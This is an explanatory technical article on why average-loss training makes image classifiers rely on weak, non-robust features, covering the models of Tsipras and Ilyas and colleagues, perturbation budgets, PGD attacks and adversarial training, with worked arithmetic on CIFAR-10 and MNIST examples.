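# Why training on average loss makes neural networks rely on weak patterns people cannot see, and what this means for security

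## What training on average loss asks of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make its outputs useful. In most applications, this means only making the average error on examples small. Networks trained this way recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and flag malicious software. However, someone can take a photograph that a network labels correctly, change each pixel too slightly for people to notice, and get a confident wrong label. One influential explanation is that training for a small average error favours any pattern that helps prediction, including patterns that people cannot see.

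The example throughout is an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs and ships. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network's input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The label $y$ names the picture's class. The network, with parameters $\theta$, takes $x$ and returns a probability for every class.

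### Expected loss and its stand-in

The theory starts from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which gives a probability to every possible pair of picture and label and stands for whatever process produces the pictures that the classifier will have to label. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ puts a number on how bad the network's answer is for one pair. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution:

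$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody has $\mathcal{D}$. In the early 1990s Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the usual way round the problem, which is to replace the expected loss with the average over the $n$ training examples in hand,

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i),$$

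and to choose the parameters that make this average smallest. The procedure has the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Standard training, in what follows, means ERM by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, with no term for worst-case inputs.

In Vapnik's analysis, a low average loss on the training data makes a low expected loss likely when there is plenty of data relative to the capacity of the family of functions being considered. He measures capacity as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. When there is little data relative to capacity, even zero training error does not guarantee a low expected loss. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, for today's very large networks, such bounds on expected loss can hold but be too loose to be informative.

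In practice, people set some examples aside before training and compute the average loss on those. Since the parameters do not depend on the held-out examples, the result is an unbiased estimate of performance on the distribution. It is also fairly precise. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Vapnik compared methods this way on digits from the US mail. A five-layer network trained by ERM on 9,709 examples got 5.1% of 2,007 test digits wrong, against roughly 2.5% for people.

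Average error is a sensible measure of success because, if tomorrow's pictures come from the same distribution as the test pictures, the classifier will err about as often on them as it did in the test. But the average weights each picture by how often it occurs, so a picture that would almost never occur by chance, such as one that somebody has altered pixel by pixel to cause an error, contributes almost nothing to it.

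### Any function of the picture can be a feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from the input to a real number. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, in which a cat's features are its whiskers, ears and tail. A function that measures how furry the animal looks is a feature, and so is the sum of 700 scattered pixel values, half of them with a minus sign.

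Their framework shows what the loss does with such functions. Take only cats ($y = +1$) and dogs ($y = -1$), and let the classifier multiply each feature $f$ by a weight $w_f$, add up the results with a constant $b$, and predict from the sign of the total. The simplest loss that rewards agreement between the total and the label is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y f(x)].$$

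Each feature enters the right-hand side only through $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, which measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label once all features are on a common scale. Gradient descent changes $w_f$ at a rate proportional to that number, so it also changes the weight of a weak feature, one only slightly correlated with the label, but more slowly.

Ilyas and colleagues chose this loss for simplicity, and real classifiers use others. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the push on $w_f$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,\sigma(-y\,s(x))\,]$, where $s(x)$ is the classifier's total and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Pictures that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin now count for less. The expression still contains only pictures, labels and the classifier's outputs.

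Neither formula has a term for whether a person could see the feature, name it, or accept it as a reason to call the picture a cat. The loss therefore doesn't favour ears and a tail over another function that predicts equally well, though the network's architecture or the path that gradient descent takes may still favour some features over others. Human judgement does enter through the labels, but a label records only what the picture shows, not how to recognise it.

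### Two senses of "imperceptible"

Researchers use "imperceptible" to describe both a change that leaves a picture looking the same and a pattern in unaltered pictures that correlates with the label but that people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues use both senses within a few lines, writing first of natural inputs that someone has imperceptibly perturbed and then of features that are predictive yet imperceptible.

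A pattern that people overlook is often faint enough for a small change to erase, but not always. Suppose that most cats in a collection sat under warm lamps, so that red values in their pictures exceeded blue ones by 0.2 on average. People tend to discount the tint of lamplight and might never think of it as a cue. Yet lowering every red value by 0.03 and raising every blue value by the same amount would close less than a third of the gap, so erasing the pattern would take a larger change. A small change can also fool a model without exploiting any predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran of adversarial examples that do this by acting on a quirk of the model.

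Researchers call a predictive feature robust if it stays predictive under every allowed small change to the input, and non-robust if such a change can remove or reverse its link with the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes this as a distinction between features that humans perceive and features that they do not. The formal definitions refer only to changes to the input, so the further claim that people cannot see non-robust features, though plausible for photographs, needs its own evidence.

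What people notice also depends on how they are tested. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which perturbed images fooled people who had limited time to look. In another, participants guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did better than chance for most of the images. So "imperceptible" is shorthand for "a person looking normally would see no relevant difference".

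### Budgets, attacks and the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model errs while a person sees no relevant difference. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the stock illustration, two pictures of a panda that look identical, of which the network gets only one right. To make "slightly" testable, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the change $\delta$. The attacker then looks for

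$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{with a wrong label for } x'.$$

Most work uses one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 as 0.5. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. But the $\ell_2$ budget would let an attacker change a single value by half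 its range.

The first argument for $\ell_\infty$ was based on the precision of digital images, which often store each value in 8 bits and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Today's budgets are several times larger and rest on the looser idea that pictures within the budget look alike to people. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present the $\ell_\infty$ ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and call for better ones. The stand-in is crude, because a tiny rotation of a photograph can exceed the budget while looking harmless, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget above 0.5 would let an attacker turn every picture into the same grey square.

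A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a given attack within a fixed budget. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the standard way to 99.2% clean accuracy, but a simple one-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. The budget is large because the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after such changes. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a stronger attack may cause errors that a weaker one did not. Bunzel's comparison therefore uses AutoAttack, a standardised combination of four attacks.

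Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. White-box tests deliberately assume full knowledge to measure how a system performs in the worst case. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker targeting an image classifier knows its task, knows that its inputs are pixels, and can guess what kind of pictures it was trained on. That is often enough to train a substitute model and make adversarial examples against it. An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model and also fools another.

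The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves downhill. PGD holds the parameters still, takes the gradient with respect to the picture, and moves uphill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

For each of the 3,072 values, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The attacker moves every value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. The projection $\Pi_{x+\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, then moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within a limit of 8/255 and took 7 or 20 steps of 2/255. PGD is a local search, so its failure on a picture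 does not prove that no adversarial example exists. They also ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures per collection. The final losses were close together, which suggests that PGD seldom misses a much higher loss, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

If the maximum loss that an attacker can reach is what matters, it can go into the objective. The worst-case loss is

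$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst loss that a small allowed change to each training picture can cause, averaged over the pictures. It searches for the most damaging allowed change to each picture, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the unaltered pictures.

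### From spam filters to predictive patterns

People were evading learned classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli date research on these attacks to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. In 2013, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the classifier's gradient to evade nonlinear classifiers as well, which some researchers had hoped would be harder to fool.

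In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They were trying to understand what image networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see the object or its background change. Instead the changes were almost invisible, and the search succeeded on every picture they tried. Random noise did far less harm. Networks still labeled about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but they mislabeled every adversarial digit, even though the distortion was roughly a sixteenth as large. Many of the examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so the accidents of one training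 run could not easily explain them. Szegedy and colleagues pictured them as rare "pockets" in the space of inputs that random sampling would seldom hit.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation a year later. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. They also pointed out that standard training doesn't require the learned function to resist such changes. Mądry and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by making resistance to these changes the training objective.

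In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial examples can result from successful training, rather than from a defect that training failed to remove. They built an artificial classification problem in which any highly accurate classifier has to use features that a small change can reverse, so success at the standard objective makes the classifier vulnerable even with unlimited data. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues extended the argument to real photographs and claimed that adversarial vulnerability results directly from models' sensitivity to features that generalise well. They argued that the vulnerability will persist where useful non-robust features exist and nothing in training discourages a model from using them, but they did not claim to have found the only cause.

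## How many weak features add up to an accurate but fragile prediction

The artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues built has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Every input consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1), \text{ independently.}$$

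Here $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Each weak feature is shifted slightly towards the sign of the label, but the noise is far larger than the shift. In a picture of an animal, the strong feature could be the shape of the ears, which usually indicates the class, and the weak features could be faint differences in brightness scattered over the image.

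### Ten thousand weak features against one strong one

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. This figure is $\Phi(0.03)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $s$.

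Now average the weak features. When independent normal variables are added, their means add and so do their variances, so the sum has mean $d\eta y$ and variance $d$. Dividing by $d$ divides the mean by $d$ and the variance by $d^2$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\eta y,\ \frac{1}{d}\right).$$

Averaging leaves the lean at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3)$, about 99.9%.

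The most accurate possible classifier adds up the evidence from both kinds of feature, measured in log-odds. Each weak feature contributes $2\eta x_i$, which favours the correct class by only 0.0018 on average, but ten thousand of them together contribute an average of 18. The strong feature contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, so it almost never changes the prediction. This classifier is right on 99.95% of inputs, and nearly all of its accuracy comes from features that are nearly useless on their own.

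### The same small shift in every feature

Suppose an attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ and subtracts $0.06\,y$ from every weak feature. The average of the weak features then has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(-\eta y, 1/d)$, which is the one it normally has for the opposite class, so the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average drops from 99.9% to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that relies on that feature is still right 95% of the time.

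The shift is 6% of one feature's standard deviation. If the pixel values in a set of photographs had a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, the same shift would be about 4/255 of that range, half the maximum change usually allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10 images.

Smaller shifts also do damage, as the formula $\Phi\big((\eta-\varepsilon)\sqrt{d}\big)$ shows:

| Shift of every weak feature | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of the strong feature |
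|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

Having more features lets a model predict accurately from weaker ones, which an attacker can reverse with a smaller shift. Clean accuracy depends on $\eta\sqrt{d}$, while the shift the attacker needs depends on $\eta$ alone. With 100 weak features, the average reaches 99.9% accuracy only if each has a lean of 0.3, and a shift of 0.6 reverses that lean. With a million features, a lean of 0.003 is enough, and a shift of 0.006 reverses it. But if the lean stayed at 0.03 while the number of features grew to a million, a shift of 0.02 would do almost nothing, because the remaining lean of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero.

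### Why random testing misses the weakness

If someone tested this classifier by raising or lowering each weak feature by the same 0.06 at random, the changes would mostly cancel. Their average would have mean zero and standard deviation $0.06/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0006$, a hundredth of the coordinated shift, and the classifier's accuracy would fall by about 0.002 percentage points. A typical input would cross the boundary only if at least three quarters of the 10,000 random changes went the wrong way, and the chance of that is below $10^{-540}$. Even with random changes of 3 per feature, fifty times the attacker's, the classifier would still be right about 83% of the time.

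The factor of 100 is $\sqrt{d}$. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) generalizes this result to linear classifiers, which are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Fawzi (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*, with bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves.

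Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out what this means for testing. Let an input with $n$ values lie at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary, and add a random change from a ball of radius $r \ge \varepsilon$. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

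For a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$) and a ball whose radius is five times the size of the smallest attack, this is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$, so no feasible number of random trials would find the error.

They also tested this on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks to separate pairs of classes, looked for the smallest successful attack on each test picture, and then applied 2,000 random changes of up to a set multiple of that attack's length. In the median class pair, attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures. Among those pictures, the network misclassified only 2.6% at least once in 2,000 tries when the random changes were up to five times as long as the attack. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%, so the protection is far from complete. Both figures are much higher than a flat boundary would allow, so the real boundaries curve or lie closer than the attack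 found. On the larger ImageNet photographs, where $n$ is about 150,000, random changes up to ten times as long as the attack caused errors on 2.5% of the vulnerable pictures for one network and 1.4% for another.

Random noise also mostly cancels out across pixels, so training on it gives little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits after randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at every pixel. A one-step attack of the same size caused errors on 86.2% of pictures, compared with 89.4% without the noise training.

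### The linear argument

The arithmetic behind the coordinated shift had already appeared in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. For a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, the most damaging change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

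The change in the total grows in proportion to $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the weights, in which a person would not recognise anything to do with 3s and 7s.

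The argument is incomplete because a large change in the total matters only relative to the total for an unaltered input, which may also grow with $n$. If every pixel leaned towards the correct class by more than $\varepsilon$, no attack limited to $\varepsilon$ per pixel could reverse the average, even with a million pixels. The model of Tsipras and colleagues includes features that lean towards the correct class by less than $\varepsilon$, and training puts weight on them because together they improve accuracy.

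It is less certain that this argument extends from linear classifiers to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that whole networks behave almost linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing networks' outputs along straight lines through the input space. A picture and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region, and the networks were significantly more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper treats these results as a refutation of the linear explanation, but they only rule out exact linearity near the input. Small changes can still add up as long as the output climbs fairly steadily, which is possible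 for a function made up of many short linear pieces.

### The price of accuracy in the model

A cleverer classifier might be expected to use the weak features and still withstand the shift. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out for every classifier, linear or not, and with any amount of data. Write $q$ for the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs. Against an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of at least $2\eta$,

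$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\; q.$$

When $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof uses two kinds of input that no classifier can tell apart. If class $+1$ is cats and class $-1$ is dogs, the first kind is a cat whose strong feature correctly points to "cat" but whose weak features an attacker has each lowered by $2\eta$. The second is an unaltered dog whose strong feature wrongly points to "cat". The attack gives the cat's weak features the same distribution as a dog's, so the two kinds of input are statistically identical. Any classifier therefore labels both "cat" at the same rate, which is correct for the cats and wrong for the dogs.

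Let $A$ be the error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $B$ the error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$q = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad \text{accuracy after the shift} = pB + (1-p)A.$$

The strong feature is misleading in only 5% of clean inputs, but 95% of attacked inputs look like those cases. Each percentage point of clean error from those cases therefore adds 19 points of accuracy under attack, and errors on other clean inputs add less. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has $A = 0$ and $B = 1$, so it is 95% accurate with or without the attack and meets the bound exactly. The most accurate classifier gets 99.95% of clean inputs right but only about 0.6% of attacked inputs.

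### Which classifier training selects

Robust classifiers exist in this model, so whether training finds one depends on the training objective. In Theorem 2.2, Tsipras and colleagues analyse a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the average of $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$ plus a penalty on the squared length of $w$. They assume $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, and set the penalty so that $w$ has length 1. Minimising the expected loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives accuracy $p$ both on clean inputs and against any budget below 1.

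The $w$ that minimises the expected loss gives all the weak features equal weight, because they are interchangeable and the loss is convex. They then act as a single combined feature $z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum x_i$, which for $\eta = 4/\sqrt{d}$ has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(4y, 1)$. If $z$ had a weight below $1/\sqrt{2}$, it could not reliably outweigh the strong feature when that feature was wrong, and the average loss would exceed $0.016\,(1-p)$, which is at least 0.0004 when $p \le 0.975$. Using $z$ alone gives an average loss below 0.0004. The minimiser therefore gives $z$ at least as much weight as the strong feature, so an attacker who can reverse $z$ can reverse almost every answer.

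Under the worst-case loss, the attacker lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, so the minimiser sets all those weights to zero. Tsipras and colleagues chose the support vector machine and the constant 0.975 for mathematical convenience, and write that the proofs carry over to logistic regression.

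As a rule of thumb for real data, this calculation suggests that a linear classifier under attack should use only inputs whose average agreement with the label, $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$, is at least $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues checked this on handwritten 5s and 7s from MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Standard training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a threshold set by $\varepsilon$. The standard classifier got 98.4% of the training pictures and 92.1% of the test pictures right, but only 15% of the test pictures under attack. The adversarially trained classifier got 94.1% of the training pictures right, and 76.1% of them under attack. Its reported test accuracies, 74.65% under attack and 70.05% without one, contain a mistake, because an attacker who is free to leave a picture unchanged cannot raise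 accuracy.

A further test used standard training throughout but supplied only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. With only a few strong pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This fits the theoretical model well, though a linear classifier on two digits is about as close to the model's assumptions as real data get. Some of the weak correlations may have been accidents of the sample. In $N$ tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around $\sqrt{N}$, and standard training gives weight to imbalances of this kind too.

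### When some directions are noisier than others

All the weak features so far have had the same amount of noise. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general model, in which $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma)$. The vector $\mu$ holds each feature's lean, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The classifier that fits this distribution best predicts

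$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

If the features vary independently, each feature's weight is its lean divided by its variance, so a feature with a tiny lean can get a large weight if it varies little enough. Suppose one feature has a lean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a lean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are 1 and 40. Together the two features give 98.7% accuracy, against 84% for the first feature alone. But a change with a Euclidean length of 0.125, almost all of it in the second feature, can move a typical input to the decision boundary, even though the class means are about 2 apart.

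Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between two ways of measuring a change $\delta$. The data supply one, the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, which counts in units of the data's own spread. A change of 0.1 in the second feature is two standard deviations, and the same change in the first is a tenth of one. The attacker's $\ell_2$ budget treats them as equal. Their Theorem 1 considers an attacker who pays a price $C$ for larger changes, and shows that the loss rises in proportion to

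$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d.$$

For a fixed total variance, this expression is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. With two directions, a total variance of 2 and $C = 20$, it is about 0.2 if the variances are equal and about 3.1 if they are 1.9 and 0.1. The loss in this theorem measures how improbable the attacker can make an input look, and $\mu$ doesn't appear in it, so it doesn't directly give the number of wrong labels.

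For the labels there is a cleaner result, which Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses and credits to earlier work. Against an $\ell_2$ budget smaller than the length of $\mu$, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy has the weights

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ grows with the budget. It treats every direction as if it had extra variance $\tau$, which hardly matters for noisy features and greatly reduces the weight of quiet ones. In the two-feature example, a budget of 0.51 corresponds to $\tau = 1$, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.1. Clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 85%, while accuracy under attack goes from practically zero to 69%. Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues describes the same kind of blending for adversarial training in their likelihood model, where the covariance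 that the classifier learns moves towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

Robust training also brings the direction of the weights closer to the line between the class means. In the example, the standard classifier's weights point 83 degrees away from that line, and the robust classifier's point 6 degrees away. Ilyas and colleagues describe this effect in their Theorem 3 and offer it as an explanation of why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

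When the noise in the features is independent and has equal variance, adding $\tau$ changes only the length of the weight vector. Standard training then already gives the most robust classifier against an $\ell_2$ attacker, without reducing accuracy. Kumano proves this for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learns many such tasks. So weak features alone don't create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The conflict arises only when the classifier could instead use a feature that is harder to attack, such as the strong feature of Tsipras and colleagues or a noisy feature with a large lean.

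### How much depends on the assumptions

The averaging step relies on the noise being independent. If every pair of weak features had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the average would level off near 0.01 instead of shrinking towards zero, and the accuracy of the 10,000-feature average would drop from 99.9% to 62%. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far more strongly correlated. But the loss of accuracy depends on the pattern of correlation. Suppose the correlation comes from overall brightness, which raises or lowers all pixels together, while the class signal raises half of the pixels and lowers the other half. A classifier that gives the second half negative weights cancels the brightness and restores the accuracy to 99.9%, and the attacker's shift still works with its signs adjusted. Correlated noise therefore limits which weak patterns a classifier can use, but doesn't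 rule them all out. The model of Ilyas and colleagues covers correlated noise, since $\Sigma$ can be any covariance matrix.

The bound in Theorem 2.1 applies only when the strong feature is imperfect. It restricts only classifiers that are more accurate than the strong feature, and at $p = 1$ it restricts nothing, because a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier then exists. Whether photographs contain visible cues that predict the label perfectly is an empirical question. Even if they do, standard training could still miss the robust classifier.

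With a budget of $2\eta$, the attacker can imitate the other class exactly. The table above shows that accuracy falls at smaller budgets too, but for budgets below about 0.014 the weak average remains more accurate under attack than the strong feature. In that range a defender would do better to keep the weak features. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar case, a model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues in which each feature has a lean of about 1, the noise can be much larger, and the budget is small compared with the lean. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but its weights are mostly noise, which an attacker can exploit. This fragility comes from too little data. With a number of examples that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, the noise in the weights averages out and the classifier becomes robust while still using every feature.

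*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reaches a similarly mild conclusion for very flexible classifiers. It proves that a robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the most accurate boundary, or of order $\varepsilon$ in smoother cases. This is compatible with Theorem 2.1 because a small enough budget is harmless for any fixed distribution, whereas Tsipras and colleagues let the lean shrink as the dimension grows and keep the budget at twice the lean.

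Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) have a different complaint. In *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, they call the set-up somewhat misleading because it suggests that a classifier could reach the best accuracy on non-robust features alone. In their experience, only a combination of robust and non-robust features matches standard training. They propose a variant with seven independent features, each right 80% of the time. Four have size 0.01 and three have size 1. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time by exact count (the paper's approximation gives 94.4%), and an attacker with a budget of 0.02 reduces that to zero. The three large features alone give 89.6%, with or without the attack. The four small ones alone also give 89.6% without the attack, if a coin toss settles ties.

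Their results on CIFAR-10 support the complaint only weakly. In their main method, the part of the network trained to be non-robust reached 94.7% clean accuracy alone, compared with 91.1% for the robust part and 95.2% for the combination. The original model can also show the behavior they want if it uses 3,000 weak features instead of 10,000. The weak average and the strong feature are then each right 95% of the time, and the best combination of the two is right 98.3% of the time. The attacker's shift of 0.06 lowers that combination's accuracy to about 22%.

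## Experiments that isolate the patterns people cannot see

Photographs don't come with a list of strong and weak features, as the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues does, so nobody can look up whether a photograph contains many weak, fragile features that together predict its class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore wrote definitions that apply to any function of a picture, then used trained networks to remove or isolate fragile features without listing them.

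### Useful, robust and non-robust

They first shift and scale every feature $f$ so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation is still at least $\gamma$ after an attacker has made the most harmful allowed change to every input:

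$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. This means an attacker must be able to push the feature's average correlation below zero, so a feature that loses only part of its correlation still counts as robust.

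The average of the 10,000 weak features with a lean of 0.03, once rescaled, has $\rho = 0.95$. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can lower this correlation to $-0.95$, so under these definitions the average is useful and non-robust. The strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, has $\rho = 0.90$ and keeps a correlation of 0.84 under the same attack. If the budget is only 0.01, the average keeps a correlation of 0.63 and counts as robust, so robustness depends on the budget as well as the feature.

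ERM does not separate the robust feature from the non-robust one because its loss depends only on unaltered inputs and includes no term like the infimum. Under the simple correlation loss, a feature gains weight in proportion to its $\rho$, so in the example the fragile average gains weight slightly faster than the strong feature.

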